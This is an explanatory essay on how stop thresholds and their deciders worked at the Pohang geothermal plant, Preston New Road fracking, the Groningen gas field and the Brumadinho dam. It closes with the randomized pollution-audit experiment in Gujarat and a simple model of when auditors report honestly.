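Most projects of this kind use the same traffic-light colours as civil engineers and monitor earthquake magnitude. At amber the operator adjusts the pumping, and at red the operator stops it, at least for a time. Each extra unit of magnitude means ten times the ground movement on a seismograph and about 32 times the energy. People seldom feel an earthquake much below magnitude 2 unless they are close to it.

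A red light set at the magnitude people fear would come on after the harm was done. It has to be lower for two reasons. The shaking can continue or grow after the pumps stop, and the earthquake that turns the light red may itself be large. The Gutenberg–Richter law gives a way to estimate how often that will happen. In a large set of earthquakes, the number N at or above magnitude M is roughly

N = 10^(a − bM)

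The constant a reflects how active the place is, and b reflects how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get bigger. For natural earthquakes b is usually close to 1. With b = 1 and a = 3:

| Magnitude at or above | Expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 316 |
| 1.5 | 32 |
| 2.9 | 1.3 |

Dividing one row by another removes a. Of the earthquakes at or above magnitude 0.5, 10^−2.4, or about 0.4%, reach 2.9. This is the chance that the first earthquake to trigger a red light set at 0.5 is already 2.9 or larger. Raising the limit to 1.5 makes that chance ten times as large, 10^−1.4, or about 4%. Operators want the higher limit because it also cuts the number of stops by a factor of about ten.

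The same sum can be run backwards. If F is the feared magnitude and the authorities will accept a chance ε that the first red light is already that bad, the limit should be

L = F + log₁₀(ε) / b

For a feared magnitude of 3, an accepted 1% chance of reaching it and b = 1, the limit is magnitude 1. This makes no allowance for earthquakes growing larger after pumping stops, so a careful regulator would set the limit lower. The chance applies to each crossing separately. An operator that may restart after every red light and crosses 0.5 25 times has about a 10% chance of causing at least one earthquake of magnitude 2.9 or more.

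### Pohang: a project with its own traffic light

The Pohang plant was a pilot meant to produce just over one megawatt of electricity. The government and industry jointly funded it from 2010. The site's owner, Nexgeo, led a consortium that included a state geology institute, Seoul National University and the steelmaker POSCO. They drilled two wells more than four kilometres deep and stimulated them five times between early 2016 and September 2017.

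At Pohang, the consortium wrote the traffic-light rules and read the instruments itself. Korean journalists reported in 2019 that it had also raised the stopping magnitude from 2.0 to 2.5 in December 2016, during the second round of pumping. That round produced a magnitude 2.3 earthquake. A magnitude 3.1 earthquake followed on 15 April 2017, shortly after the third round.

For the fourth round, in August 2017, the consortium brought in European researchers to try a gentler method, with pumping that rose and fell in cycles. Hofmann, Zimmermann and colleagues (2019), in *First field application of cyclic soft stimulation at the Pohang Enhanced Geothermal System site*, set out the stricter traffic light that went with it:

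| Magnitude | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | Continue as planned |
| 1.0 to 1.4 | Cap or reduce the pumping rate |
| 1.4 to 1.7 | Drop to the lowest rate, or let water out if already there |
| 1.7 and above | Let water flow back out; no more pumping without a new risk assessment |

The aim was to keep earthquakes below magnitude 2.0. An alarm at one seismograph sent an email to the team, who worked out the magnitude by hand and adjusted the pumps. The rule worked as written this time. The largest earthquake was magnitude 1.9, and nothing bigger followed while the team let the water out over about a month.

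But the red threshold, magnitude 1.7, was only 0.3 below the 2.0 the team wanted to avoid. The team chose that margin because, for most of the December 2016 round, no earthquake had exceeded the previous largest by more than 0.3. That pattern broke down late in the round, after crews had injected about 3,600 cubic metres. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law with b = 1, half of all earthquakes of magnitude 1.7 or above reach 2.0. To cut that share to 1%, the red threshold would have had to be magnitude 0.

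The team also had little to lose by stopping early in August, because it mainly wanted to show that it could pump gently. Hofmann and colleagues rank five objectives, with testing the new method first and staying below magnitude 2.0 second. Making the well flow better, the purpose of the whole project, came last.

In September the consortium went back to the well that had produced the April earthquake. According to the prosecutors' case, reported in Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict 5 People Related to 'Pohang Earthquake Trigger'*, it injected 1,722 tons of water instead of the planned 320. On 15 November, two months after pumping ended, a magnitude 5.5 earthquake struck the city. It injured about a hundred people and damaged more than 27,000 buildings and other structures. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Court clears geothermal project officials in 2017 Pohang quake case* puts the losses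 at 332 billion won ($226 million).

### After the magnitude 3.1

A government-appointed commission concluded in March 2019 that the plant had triggered the earthquake, as Bahk reported in *2017 Pohang earthquake triggered by geothermal plant*. According to Ellsworth, who worked on the case, water from one of the wells had entered an unknown fault that crossed the well. Each time the crews turned the pumps off or down, small earthquakes continued for weeks, and they grew over time. Ellsworth thinks the team should have recognised this as a sign that it would not take much to set off a strong one.

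Prosecutors say that after the magnitude 3.1 earthquake in April, the project's leaders concluded among themselves that pumping had caused it, but told the ministry and the supervising agency that it was an unavoidable natural event. The defendants denied negligence. Hofmann and colleagues describe the April earthquake as induced, and say the project used a gentler method in August because of earlier earthquakes above magnitude 2.0. In 2020, state auditors also blamed the ministry and the agency for failing to check the safety plan or follow up on the April earthquake.

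*Modeling of the Pohang Earthquake Probability Using the Seismogenic Index*, by Shapiro, Kim and Ree, estimates the chance of a magnitude 5.5 earthquake from the number of earthquakes that each cubic metre of injected water was causing. It puts the chance at about 15% for the project as it ran, about 3% if all injection had ended after the April earthquake, and about 1% if it had ended after the magnitude 2.3 earthquake in December. These figures are rough, because the model treats the rock as uniform and each round of pumping as independent. Taken at face value, they imply that continuing after April added 12 percentage points to the chance. Multiplied by the later damage, that is an expected loss of about $27 million, without counting the death or the injuries, which is a lot to risk on a one-megawatt pilot.

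### Where the extrapolation fails

Whether anyone could have foreseen this depends heavily on b. Members of the government commission used the project's earthquake records to estimate a b of about 0.61 for the well that produced the April event. In *Extrapolation of populations of small earthquakes to predict consequences of low-probability high impact events*, Westaway (2021) argued that the instruments and formulas had understated the smallest earthquakes, making b too low. Westaway's corrected value for the August round is 1.12.

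| b | Share of earthquakes at or above 2.0 that reach 5.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.7% |
| 1.0 | 0.03% |
| 1.12 | 0.01% |

The lowest and highest values of b give answers that differ by a factor of about 60. Nobody can estimate b precisely enough from a few dozen small earthquakes while the pumps are running. Westaway, one of the researchers on the August round, also had a stake in the argument, and the commission's members were defending their own report. A stop rule that requires agreement on b will therefore take effect too late.

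A deeper problem is that extrapolating along the line assumes that large earthquakes come from the same process as small ones. Geothermal engineers had also assumed that the volume of water limits the size of the earthquake, so the August plan capped the volume at 2,000 cubic metres. Both assumptions are reasonable while slip stays within the rock that the water has reached. At Pohang the slip continued beyond that rock, along a fault that was already under strain, and the size of the earthquake then depended on the fault. McGarr and Majer (2023), in *The 2017 Pohang, South Korea, Mw 5.4 main shock*, calculated that the seismic movement was several hundred times the volume-based limit. It had stayed within that limit until early November, so there was no sign in the records that the limit was about to fail.

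McGarr and Majer go further and argue that the earthquake may have been natural. A similar one had struck Gyeongju, 40 km to the south, 14 months earlier. If they are right, a stricter traffic light would have changed little except perhaps the date of the earthquake. They accept that nearly all published work contradicts their view. Their explanation also requires it to be a coincidence that a fault crossing the well broke two months after crews finished pumping into it. They point out that the consortium pumped only about 10 cubic metres a day on average, but that average includes the long gaps between rounds of pumping. In August alone, it pumped about 220 cubic metres a day.

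### What the courts made of a limit that nobody had imposed

On 23 July 2026 a court in Pohang acquitted five people from the project on charges of causing death and injury by professional negligence. Prosecutors had asked for prison terms of one to five years. The court accepted that pumping had triggered the earthquake, but held that the defendants had taken the steps set out in the traffic light after the April event, and that the November earthquake was bigger than standard models predicted. According to 김 (2026), *포항지진 8년 8개월 만에 형사책임 첫 판단…지열발전 관계자 5명 전원 무죄*, a report for the newspaper Seoul Shinmun, the judges found some shortcomings in how the defendants had followed the traffic light, but did not treat these as a breach of duty because no settled standard existed in Korea or abroad. The prosecutors have appealed, according to 이 (2026), *'포항촉발지진 관계자 5명 무죄' 불복한 검찰, "사실오인·법리오해" 항소*.

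A civil court in Seoul took a stricter view of the supervisors in the same month. An insurers' association had paid for damage to state buildings, including a prison, and sued to recover the money. 박 (2026) reported in *'포항지진' 관리·감독한 에기평·지질연도 배상책임* that the court ordered the consortium member Innogeo to pay about 2.3 billion won and held the supervising agency and the state geology institute jointly liable for about 600 million of it. The agency had argued that no rule gave it a specific duty to prevent earthquakes. The judges answered that its role included a duty to protect life and property. They said that because the ministry had asked for an earthquake management plan, the agency should have checked that one existed and was adequate. They also faulted it for extending the project after the April event without properly analysing the cause. The insurers, the agency and the institute have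 all appealed, and Innogeo has practically stopped trading, so it may never pay.

The largest sum is still undecided. In 2023 a court awarded residents 2 to 3 million won each for distress, but an appeal court overturned the award in May 2025 for lack of evidence of negligence. The case was still before the Supreme Court shortly before the ninth anniversary of the earthquake, according to HeadTopics' *포항지진 9주년, 범대본 대법원 상고심 적극 개입 촉구*. Nearly 500,000 people, 96% of the city, have joined such claims. If all of them won the original award, the total would be 1 to 1.5 trillion won.

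F in the opening inequality was close to zero at Pohang. The consortium had promised itself that it would keep to the limit, and breaking such a promise has not so far led to a conviction.

### Preston New Road: a red light at 0.5

England introduced its traffic light system after the company Cuadrilla caused earthquakes of magnitude 2.3 and 1.5 by fracking a well at Preese Hall, Lancashire, in 2011. Consultants working for Cuadrilla proposed a red light at magnitude 1.7. The government's reviewers thought that was too high and recommended 0.5, which ministers adopted in 2012. If an earthquake of 0.5 or more occurred during pumping, the operator had to stop for at least 18 hours, check the well and review its plan before continuing. The Oil and Gas Authority, a public regulator, oversaw the rule.

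Cuadrilla started fracking at Preston New Road on 15 October 2018. By the end of the month it had paused for earthquakes of magnitude 0.8 and 1.1, and one of magnitude 1.5 followed in December. It fractured fewer than half of the 41 sections it had planned. The stop rule was a real constraint because the company could not change the limit itself and the British Geological Survey also supplied readings.

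In February 2019, Cuadrilla and another shale company, Ineos, asked for an urgent review of the limit, and nearly fifty geoscientists supported a review in a letter to *The Times*. In April the government's shale gas commissioner, Natascha Engel, resigned, complaining that the limit amounted to a ban. Ministers had for years called for a shale industry, but they refused to change the limit.

The operator had a decent case that the 0.5 limit was too low. Hardly anyone can feel a magnitude 0.5 earthquake from two kilometres down, and lorries and quarries shake houses more. Regulators in parts of western Canada stopped fracking only at 4.0. With b = 1, a limit of 0.5 causes about 3,000 times as many stops as a limit of 4.0, and nearly all of them follow earthquakes that do no harm. Westaway also notes that the British formula exaggerated the magnitude of earthquakes that only nearby stations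 recorded, so some earthquakes recorded above 0.5 were probably smaller than that. The Geological Survey later introduced a correction.

But the case rests on whether a small earthquake is harmful in itself, whereas the limit was meant to treat a magnitude 0.5 earthquake as a warning of a larger one. Canada's limits also applied in places with far fewer people, so an earthquake of the same magnitude put less at risk there.

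Cuadrilla began fracturing a second well on 15 August 2019. On 21 August, a magnitude 1.6 earthquake followed a day's pumping. The crew paused, then pumped for the last time on 23 August. A magnitude 2.1 earthquake followed the next evening. On the morning of 26 August, about three days after pumping had stopped, a magnitude 2.9 earthquake shook houses across the area and cracked some plaster.

The sequence suggests that supporters and critics of the low limit had argued about the wrong part of the rule. The 1.6 earthquake exceeded both the 0.5 limit and 1.5, the sort of higher limit some scientists had suggested, so either would have turned the light red that evening. The restart condition determined what happened next. The 18-hour pause was short compared with the days that pressure needs to spread, and the rule let the operator try again after each warning, so small risks could add up.

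Under a stricter rule, a red light would have meant no pumping until the regulator had approved a new risk assessment. Cuadrilla would then probably have had to stop for months, less than a week after starting on the second well, because of an earthquake that few people are likely to have felt.

### From a limit to a moratorium

On 2 November 2019 the government stopped granting consents for fracking in England. The regulator had studied the first well and concluded that nobody could reliably predict how large the earthquakes would be. Ministers said they would reconsider only if compelling new evidence appeared. Until then Cuadrilla could work unless an earthquake was large enough to stop it. Stopping now became the default, and the industry had to show that fracking was safe before it could begin.

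The company had found it hard to get the 0.5 limit changed, but ministers could lift the moratorium on their own. Liz Truss's government did so on 22 September 2022, during an energy crisis, and Jacob Rees-Mogg, the minister responsible, argued that the limit was too low. Rishi Sunak restored the moratorium five weeks later, after replacing Truss as prime minister. Neither change followed an earthquake or a new measurement. The Geological Survey's review, which ministers published on the day they lifted the moratorium, had found that forecasting earthquakes caused by fracking was still a scientific challenge.

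In October 2025 the Labour energy secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to replace the moratorium with a permanent legal ban. A minister who wanted to resume fracking would then need a vote in Parliament. The ban's scope will also depend on how it defines fracking. The existing law counts only operations that use more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid in one stage or 10,000 in total, so a company that fractures rock with less falls outside the definition.

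### Groningen: the state as interested decider

The Groningen gas field is the largest in Europe, and the Dutch state had a share in it from the start. NAM, a company owned equally by Shell and ExxonMobil, ran the wells. The treasury received roughly €360 billion over the life of the field through a state partner, taxes and other payments, while the two oil companies received about €65 billion. The minister of economic affairs, who approved the production plans and so decided how much gas could safely be extracted, belonged to a government that kept about 85% of the proceeds.

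The earthquakes were modest in magnitude but shallow, and they struck beneath soft soil and brick houses not built to withstand them. The strongest until then, of magnitude 3.6, struck near the village of Huizinge on 16 August 2012. The state's mining regulator analysed the earthquake record and found that earthquakes were becoming more frequent as extraction continued, and that stronger ones were possible. In January 2013 it advised the minister, Henk Kamp, to cut production as quickly and as far as was realistically possible.

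Kamp instead ordered 14 new studies, which would take most of the year. In 2013 the field produced about 54 billion cubic metres, up from about 48 billion in 2012 and the most in three decades. The treasury earned about €15 billion from natural gas that year, while the government was struggling to get its budget deficit below the European limit.

He had an argument that a court or a voter could take seriously. Groningen gas releases less heat when burned than most natural gas, and millions of boilers and cookers in the Netherlands, Germany, Belgium and France needed gas of that quality. A sudden cut in a cold winter might have left homes without heating. That risk was a reason to study how much gas those homes needed, but it hardly justified producing more than the year before while the studies were under way. The danger being monitored also grew during the research, much as at the Nicoll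 Highway, where digging continued while engineers recalculated the limits.

The state had responsibilities to the people it was putting at risk, so its share of the harm, D, ought to have been large. But the damage fell on one thinly populated province, while the revenue went to the whole country. The Dutch Safety Board found in 2015 that residents' safety had not influenced decisions about the field until 2013.

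From 2014 the government imposed annual caps and lowered them step by step, under pressure from residents and the courts. NAM also had to follow a measurement and control protocol, which set three levels for each of several quantities, including the number of earthquakes, how densely they clustered, and how violently the ground shook. At the highest, the intervention level, NAM had 48 hours to report and propose measures. The mining regulator would then advise, and the minister would decide. Reaching the intervention level did not automatically stop anything, so in the terms used here it was a demanding alert level.

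On 8 January 2018 a magnitude 3.4 earthquake struck near Zeerijp, and the shaking passed the highest level. This time the response was quick. NAM reported within two days. On 1 February the regulator advised closing the wells around Loppersum, the worst-affected area, and cutting production to 12 billion cubic metres a year. The next day the new minister, Eric Wiebes, ordered the Loppersum wells shut. At the end of March the government announced that it would end extraction by 2030.

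The Zeerijp earthquake was weaker than the one at Huizinge but had far more effect on policy, partly because the protocol set the company a deadline and made the regulator's advice hard to ignore. But stopping would also cost the state much less than in 2013. Production had fallen by more than half, gas prices had dropped, and the state's gas income was well under a third of what it had been. The courts had also struck down production decisions twice, and protest in the province had become a national issue. It is therefore hard to know what the same protocol would have achieved in 2013.

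In its February 2023 report, *Groningers before gas*, a parliamentary inquiry found that the state and the oil companies had structurally disregarded the interests of the people of Groningen, and that the Netherlands owed them a debt of honour. It also criticised officials for too readily accepting security of supply as a reason to keep production high.

In 2022 Russia cut its gas deliveries to Europe, prices reached record levels, and politicians at home and abroad asked whether Groningen should produce more. The cost of keeping the wells closed, S, had never been higher, but the government held production close to the minimum needed to keep the field available. Extraction ended on 1 October 2023, and a law that took effect in April 2024 closed the field permanently. Engineers have since been filling wells with cement, so reopening the field would be slow and expensive as well as illegal.

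Earthquakes have continued at Groningen. In November 2025, two years after gas extraction ended, another magnitude 3.4 earthquake struck near Zeerijp. It was as bad for residents as the one that had led to the closure, but there was no longer any extraction to stop.

### What the decider changed

| | Pohang | Preston New Road | Groningen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could move the limit | The developers | Ministers | Ministers |
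| Their gain from continuing | A working pilot plant | No direct income; hopes for a new industry | Most of the field's profit |
| What the top level required | Let water out and reassess the risk (August 2017) | Stop for 18 hours | A report in 48 hours, then a decision |
| Largest earthquake | 5.5 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

The ground at the three sites differed as much as the rules, so the last row does not rank the deciders. Pohang had a strained fault in hard granite that nobody knew about. At Groningen, compacting sandstone slowly loaded many faults over decades, and at Preston New Road the crew fractured shale for a few days at a time. Pohang might well have had the same disaster under an English regulator with a limit of 0.5 and an 18-hour pause, and a consortium like Pohang's might have worked at many other sites without hurting anyone.

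Of the three deciders, only the English regulator kept to a numerical limit for as long as the work lasted, and it had no income at stake. The Dutch state had the power to overrule its own regulator for five years, and later to shut a field worth billions. Neither a private operator nor a regulator acting alone could have made a promise like the 2024 law. Knowing that a public body makes the decision is therefore not much help in predicting whether it will keep to a limit, unless one also knows who receives the money.

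CATF's *Induced Seismicity and Next-Generation Geothermal* (2026), a fact sheet from an American environmental group that supports geothermal power, recommends legally requiring new projects to follow safety protocols like the US energy department's. That would give courts the settled standard that the judges in the Pohang criminal case lacked. The group also wants more research on adaptive traffic lights, which use the latest earthquakes to forecast how large the next ones could be. Such a system could have detected the worsening pattern at Pohang earlier than a fixed magnitude limit did. But it would also let whoever runs the forecast change the limit during pumping, and the dispute over b at Pohang shows how much discretion even an honest expert has in choosing a number.

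## The Brumadinho dam and the Gujarat audit experiment: who pays for the measurement

A stop threshold is useless if someone distorts the reading it depends on. The faulty strut readings at the Nicoll Highway seem to have been honest errors, but the company that would lose money by stopping often hires the people who supply the reading. In 2018 the Brazilian mining company Vale needed an outside auditor's signature to keep its mine near the town of Brumadinho running. The auditors calculated that the mine's waste dam fell well short of the safety margin recommended to Vale, but signed anyway. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019, killing 270 people. Some years earlier, economists in the Indian state of Gujarat had tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit.

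### A dam standing on its own waste

An iron mine crushes its ore, separates out the iron, and is left with a wet mass of fine particles called tailings. Dam I at Vale's Córrego do Feijão mine held these back in a valley. *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) describes how builders put up an 18-metre starter dam in 1976. As the space behind it filled, they added more banks, each standing on tailings that had already settled there. By 2013 the dam was 86 metres high. This approach, called the upstream method, needs little building material, but the upper part of the dam rests on the tailings it holds back. Vale stopped adding tailings in July 2016, but the water level inside stayed high because the dam had few working drains.

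Loose, wet tailings can liquefy. When something disturbs the grains, they tend to pack closer together. If the water between them cannot escape fast enough, it takes on the load that had been pressing the grains against each other. The friction between the grains then drops, and the whole mass flows. Engineers therefore calculate a dam's strength for drained conditions, in which the water has time to escape, and for undrained conditions, in which it does not.

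The factor of safety compares the strength of a slope with the load on it:

FS = strength resisting a slide / load driving the slide

If the soil along a possible slip surface can resist a force of 130 and the weight above it pushes with a force of 100, the factor of safety is 1.3. At 1.0, the slope is about to slide. Lower values are worse, so the stop threshold is a minimum. It is set above 1.0 because engineers can only estimate the soil's strength from a limited number of tests.

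| Factor of safety | How far the true strength can fall below the estimate before the slope slides |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 1.3 | 23% |
| 1.09 | 8% |
| 1.05 | 5% |

An engineer calculates a dam's factor of safety rather than measuring it directly, and has to choose the soil strengths and water levels used in the calculation. Whoever chooses the engineer therefore has some influence over the result.

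### Declared stable at 1.09

Brazilian mines must submit a declaration of stability for each dam twice a year, signed by a specialist auditor. Without one, operations must stop, according to iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). This makes stopping the default, but the mine owner chose and paid the auditor whose signature allowed work to continue.

An outside auditor reported an unsatisfactory factor of safety for Dam I as early as 2003, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Vale knew Brazil dam was unstable more than a decade before collapse*. In 2017 a panel of specialists convened by Vale recommended a minimum factor of safety of 1.3 for undrained conditions. The same year the consultancy Potamos calculated 1.06 for Dam I. Vale then had the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, review the dam. The subsidiary calculated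 1.09 for undrained conditions, according to World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019).

The dam passed with a safety factor of 1.09, close to what Potamos had found, because TÜV SÜD's engineers accepted a minimum of 1.05 instead of 1.3. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *O rompimento da barragem de Brumadinho foi causada por uma normalização* records that they certified it in June 2018 and again in September. The Brazilian technical standard of the time left the undrained minimum to the engineer's judgement, so they could pass the dam without hiding the 1.09. The declaration then reported only that the dam had passed.

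The 1.09 may also have been an overestimate. In March 2019, less than two months after the collapse, TÜV SÜD told Vale in a letter quoted in BBC's *Brazil dam* that it could not confirm the stability of nine dams, because the calculations had used "optimistic choices of parameters". When the next declarations were due, auditors withheld so many that the mining agency halted operations at more than 50 dams. Those dams had hardly changed in six months, but signing for them had become much riskier for the auditors.

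### What refusing would have cost the certifier

In May 2018 Makoto Namba, a TÜV SÜD engineer, told colleagues by email that the dam would probably not reach 1.3. Namba wrote that, strictly speaking, they could not sign, and the mine would then have to stop all work at once. Namba expected Vale to press them to say whether they would sign. After the collapse Namba told police that a Vale manager had asked that question, and that it had felt like pressure because TÜV SÜD could lose its contract.

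Other documents support this account. The BBC quotes a 15 May email saying the results left the firm "in a very vulnerable position". According to Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026), claimants in a German lawsuit cite papers, from the same month, in which staff warned that TÜV SÜD could lose its contracts with Vale if it refused to certify the dam.

Minas Gerais prosecutors accuse Vale of systematically pressuring auditing firms through what they call "retaliation and reward", Agência Brasil (2020) reported. They say Vale dropped Potamos after its low result and replaced another firm, Tractebel, which would not certify the dam in September 2018. If so, TÜV SÜD's engineers had seen two competitors lose work for giving the answer that their own calculation also supported. Vale denied similar allegations from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Insurance Journal's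 *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims* (2022).

An inquiry Vale set up found that the company had put obtaining declarations first, "regardless of the actual safety situation of the dam". The inquiry called this a normalisation of deviance, the term Vaughan coined for the Challenger launch.

TÜV SÜD says that its subsidiary followed Brazilian law and technical standards, that the dam was stable when the engineers signed, and that a government inspection in November 2018 found no safety problem. The dam did stand for four months after they signed, but a slope with a factor of safety of 1.01 is also stable at the time of the calculation. Asking for 1.3 leaves a margin for weak soil that nobody has sampled and for future rain.

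### Hardly any warning

At 12:28 p.m. on 25 January the face of the dam broke up in less than ten seconds. About 9.7 million cubic metres of tailings, three-quarters of what the dam held, ran out within five minutes and buried a dining hall where Vale's workers were having lunch. Families put the death toll at 272, which includes the unborn children of two women who died.

Vale monitored the dam extensively, but Robertson and colleagues found that none of the instruments had detected a precursor to the failure. Surveyors measured 14 markers along the crest about once a month. A radar unit scanned the face every three minutes, but damp air and vegetation produced false readings of up to 700 mm of movement a month. A drone filmed the dam a week before it failed, and the video shows no sign of distress. Satellite images the panel analysed afterwards show that the face moved by no more than 36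 mm in a year, which is normal for a settling tailings dam and within the radar's stated precision. Any movement threshold low enough to catch this would have been triggered repeatedly by false readings from damp air and vegetation.

The tailings moved so little because they were brittle. Rust had bonded the grains together, so the material stayed stiff until it broke and then lost most of its strength. Suppose ten equal strips of soil hold up a slope. Each carries a load of 10 and can bear 13, so the factor of safety is 1.3. A broken strip can bear only 3. If one breaks, the other nine carry 97, or 10.8 each. After two breaks, the load on each remaining strip is 11.75. After three it is 13, which is the most a strip can bear, and the next disturbance brings down the slope, which has hardly moved until then. If the factor of safety starts at 1.09, the slope collapses after two strips break.

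This also shows a weakness in the 1.3 threshold. When the panel used the peak strength from its own laboratory tests, the factor of safety came out at about 1.5, so an honest certifier with better samples could have passed the dam comfortably. A safer test for brittle material is whether the dam would stand on the strength that remains after the grains separate, and Dam I would have failed that test.

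The panel concluded that slow internal creep and heavy rain had brought the dam down, with no blast, earthquake or sudden rise in water level that might have alerted anyone. A finding that nobody could have seen the collapse coming suits Vale, the mine's owner, which acknowledges that its outside lawyers hired the panel. Grebby and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced analysis of satellite data reveals ground deformation precursors to the Brumadinho Tailings Dam collapse*, processed satellite images in a different way and found that parts of the dam had begun to move faster in the final weeks. If they are right, a warning was available from satellite data, but not from the instruments Vale was using. That left the certification as the stop rule with the best chance of preventing the disaster, and the engineers already had a warning from a calculation in May 2018.

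### Nearly eight years in the courts

Prosecutors charged 16 people with aggravated homicide in January 2020. The trial of former Vale and TÜV SÜD staff, who deny the charges, did not open in Belo Horizonte until February 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Brasilien* (2026). A 2024 court ruling spared Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, from prosecution, but he became a defendant again in June 2026, according to Estado de Minas' *Ex-presidente da Vale volta a ser réu em ações pelo desastre* (2026).

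In Munich, 1,456 relatives and survivors, along with two municipalities, are suing TÜV SÜD for more than €600 million. The court is applying Brazilian law. It heard the first of three TÜV SÜD engineers on 2 December 2026, and iG expects a decision in 2027. A separate criminal complaint in Germany is moving so slowly that it may run out of time.

Vale has paid much more, and sooner. In 2021 it agreed to a settlement worth about $7 billion with the state of Minas Gerais. The SEC (2022) accused it of misleading investors by manipulating safety audits since 2016. That case ended in March 2023 with a payment of $55.9 million, according to NYU SEED. This smaller payment was for misreporting, and Vale made it only because the dam had collapsed.

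In 2018, a certifier that refused to sign could have lost its contract within weeks, whereas one that signed would have to pay only if the dam failed and claimants on another continent won in court many years later.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Nobody is going to run a controlled experiment on dam certifiers, but any company that hires its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest. Since 1996 the High Court of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

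Under the scheme, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years running, and could lose their certificates for a false report. Despite these safeguards, regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the reports were unreliable (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile works would cost around 40,000, so some auditors cannot have been taking all the samples.

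The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 factories under the old system. For the other 233, picked at random, they changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
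3. Engineers from independent colleges turned up unannounced and repeated a random fifth of the measurements, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. These were the back-checks.
4. In the second year pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

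Near the end of the second year the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old system. The researchers could now compare what auditors had reported with what was coming out of the chimneys and drains. For soot and dust from boilers, where the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, the readings looked like this:

| Readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
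|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The auditors' readings bunched just under the limit, but the back-checks did not. Both would have bunched there if factories had cleaned up exactly as much as the law required, or if the regulator had set a limit that most factories could just about meet. Under the old system, the auditors put 7% of factories over the limit, while the colleges' back-checks found 59%. Some very clean factories also received a reading just below the limit, presumably because writing down an unremarkable number was cheaper than taking a measurement.

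Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system wrongly reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, though the bunching was still visible. Even if more honest audit firms volunteered for the new system, that cannot fully explain the drop, because firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal where the new rules applied.

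About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at factories under the old one. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the cuts came from the dirtiest factories, not from those just over the limit. This pattern matched how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. The 0.21 estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty factories under the old system, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

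Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

### Which change did the work?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each one separately, so the data give only hints about their individual effects. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no such jump under the old. This is only a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time. Back-checks may also have improved accuracy. After surprise visits to old-system factories checked auditors' readings, those auditors became more accurate at other old-system factories, where they had previously had no reason to expect a check.

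Higher income by itself does not explain the results. A firm working under both systems had the extra money whichever factory it visited, but it reported more honestly only under the new rules. Paying for accuracy was probably not enough by itself either. An auditor who invented the numbers saved about 26,000 rupees in travel and laboratory costs, while the gap between the highest and lowest fee was only 17,500 rupees. Some auditors must also have feared losing their place in the scheme or their certificate, or been glad to do the job properly once somebody paid for it.

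The same team tried a simpler remedy at some of the factories by having the regulator inspect more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that roughly doubling the number of inspections did little to reduce pollution. Inspectors were already using their own judgement to visit the worst polluters, and the extra visits mostly turned up violations too small for the regulator to punish.

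Gujarat's regulator added random assignment of auditors to its rules in 2015. From 2019 it went further in Surat, where instruments in factory chimneys send readings continuously and factories trade permits for the soot and dust they emit. Emissions at the participating factories fell by 20 to 30%. The audit experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might collude with the auditors.

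### Choosing, paying and checking

Whoever hires an auditor usually chooses it, pays it and decides whether anyone looks over its work. These powers affect its honesty in different ways. Suppose an auditor finds a factory over the limit. Let R be the future income it would lose by saying so, E the money it saves by not doing the work properly, L its loss if somebody exposes a false report, and c the chance of that happening. An auditor who cares only about money reports the truth if

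cL ≥ R + E

If E is the 26,000 rupees above and R is one lost audit at the old price of 24,000, a 20% chance of a check means L has to be 250,000 rupees, more than ten times the fee. If the factory no longer chooses the auditor, R disappears and L can drop to 130,000. Raising the chance of a check to 50% then lowers the required L to 52,000.

Changing who pays the auditor achieves little if the factory still chooses the auditor. The factory can't withhold the fee, but it can pick a more lenient auditor the next year. A fixed central fee does stop factories from bidding the price down until auditors can't afford to take samples. Random assignment alone is also weak, because an auditor who doesn't need to please a client can still stay at home and make up the numbers if nobody checks the work. And a factory that neither chooses nor pays the auditor can still offer a bribe, which takes the place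 of R in the formula.

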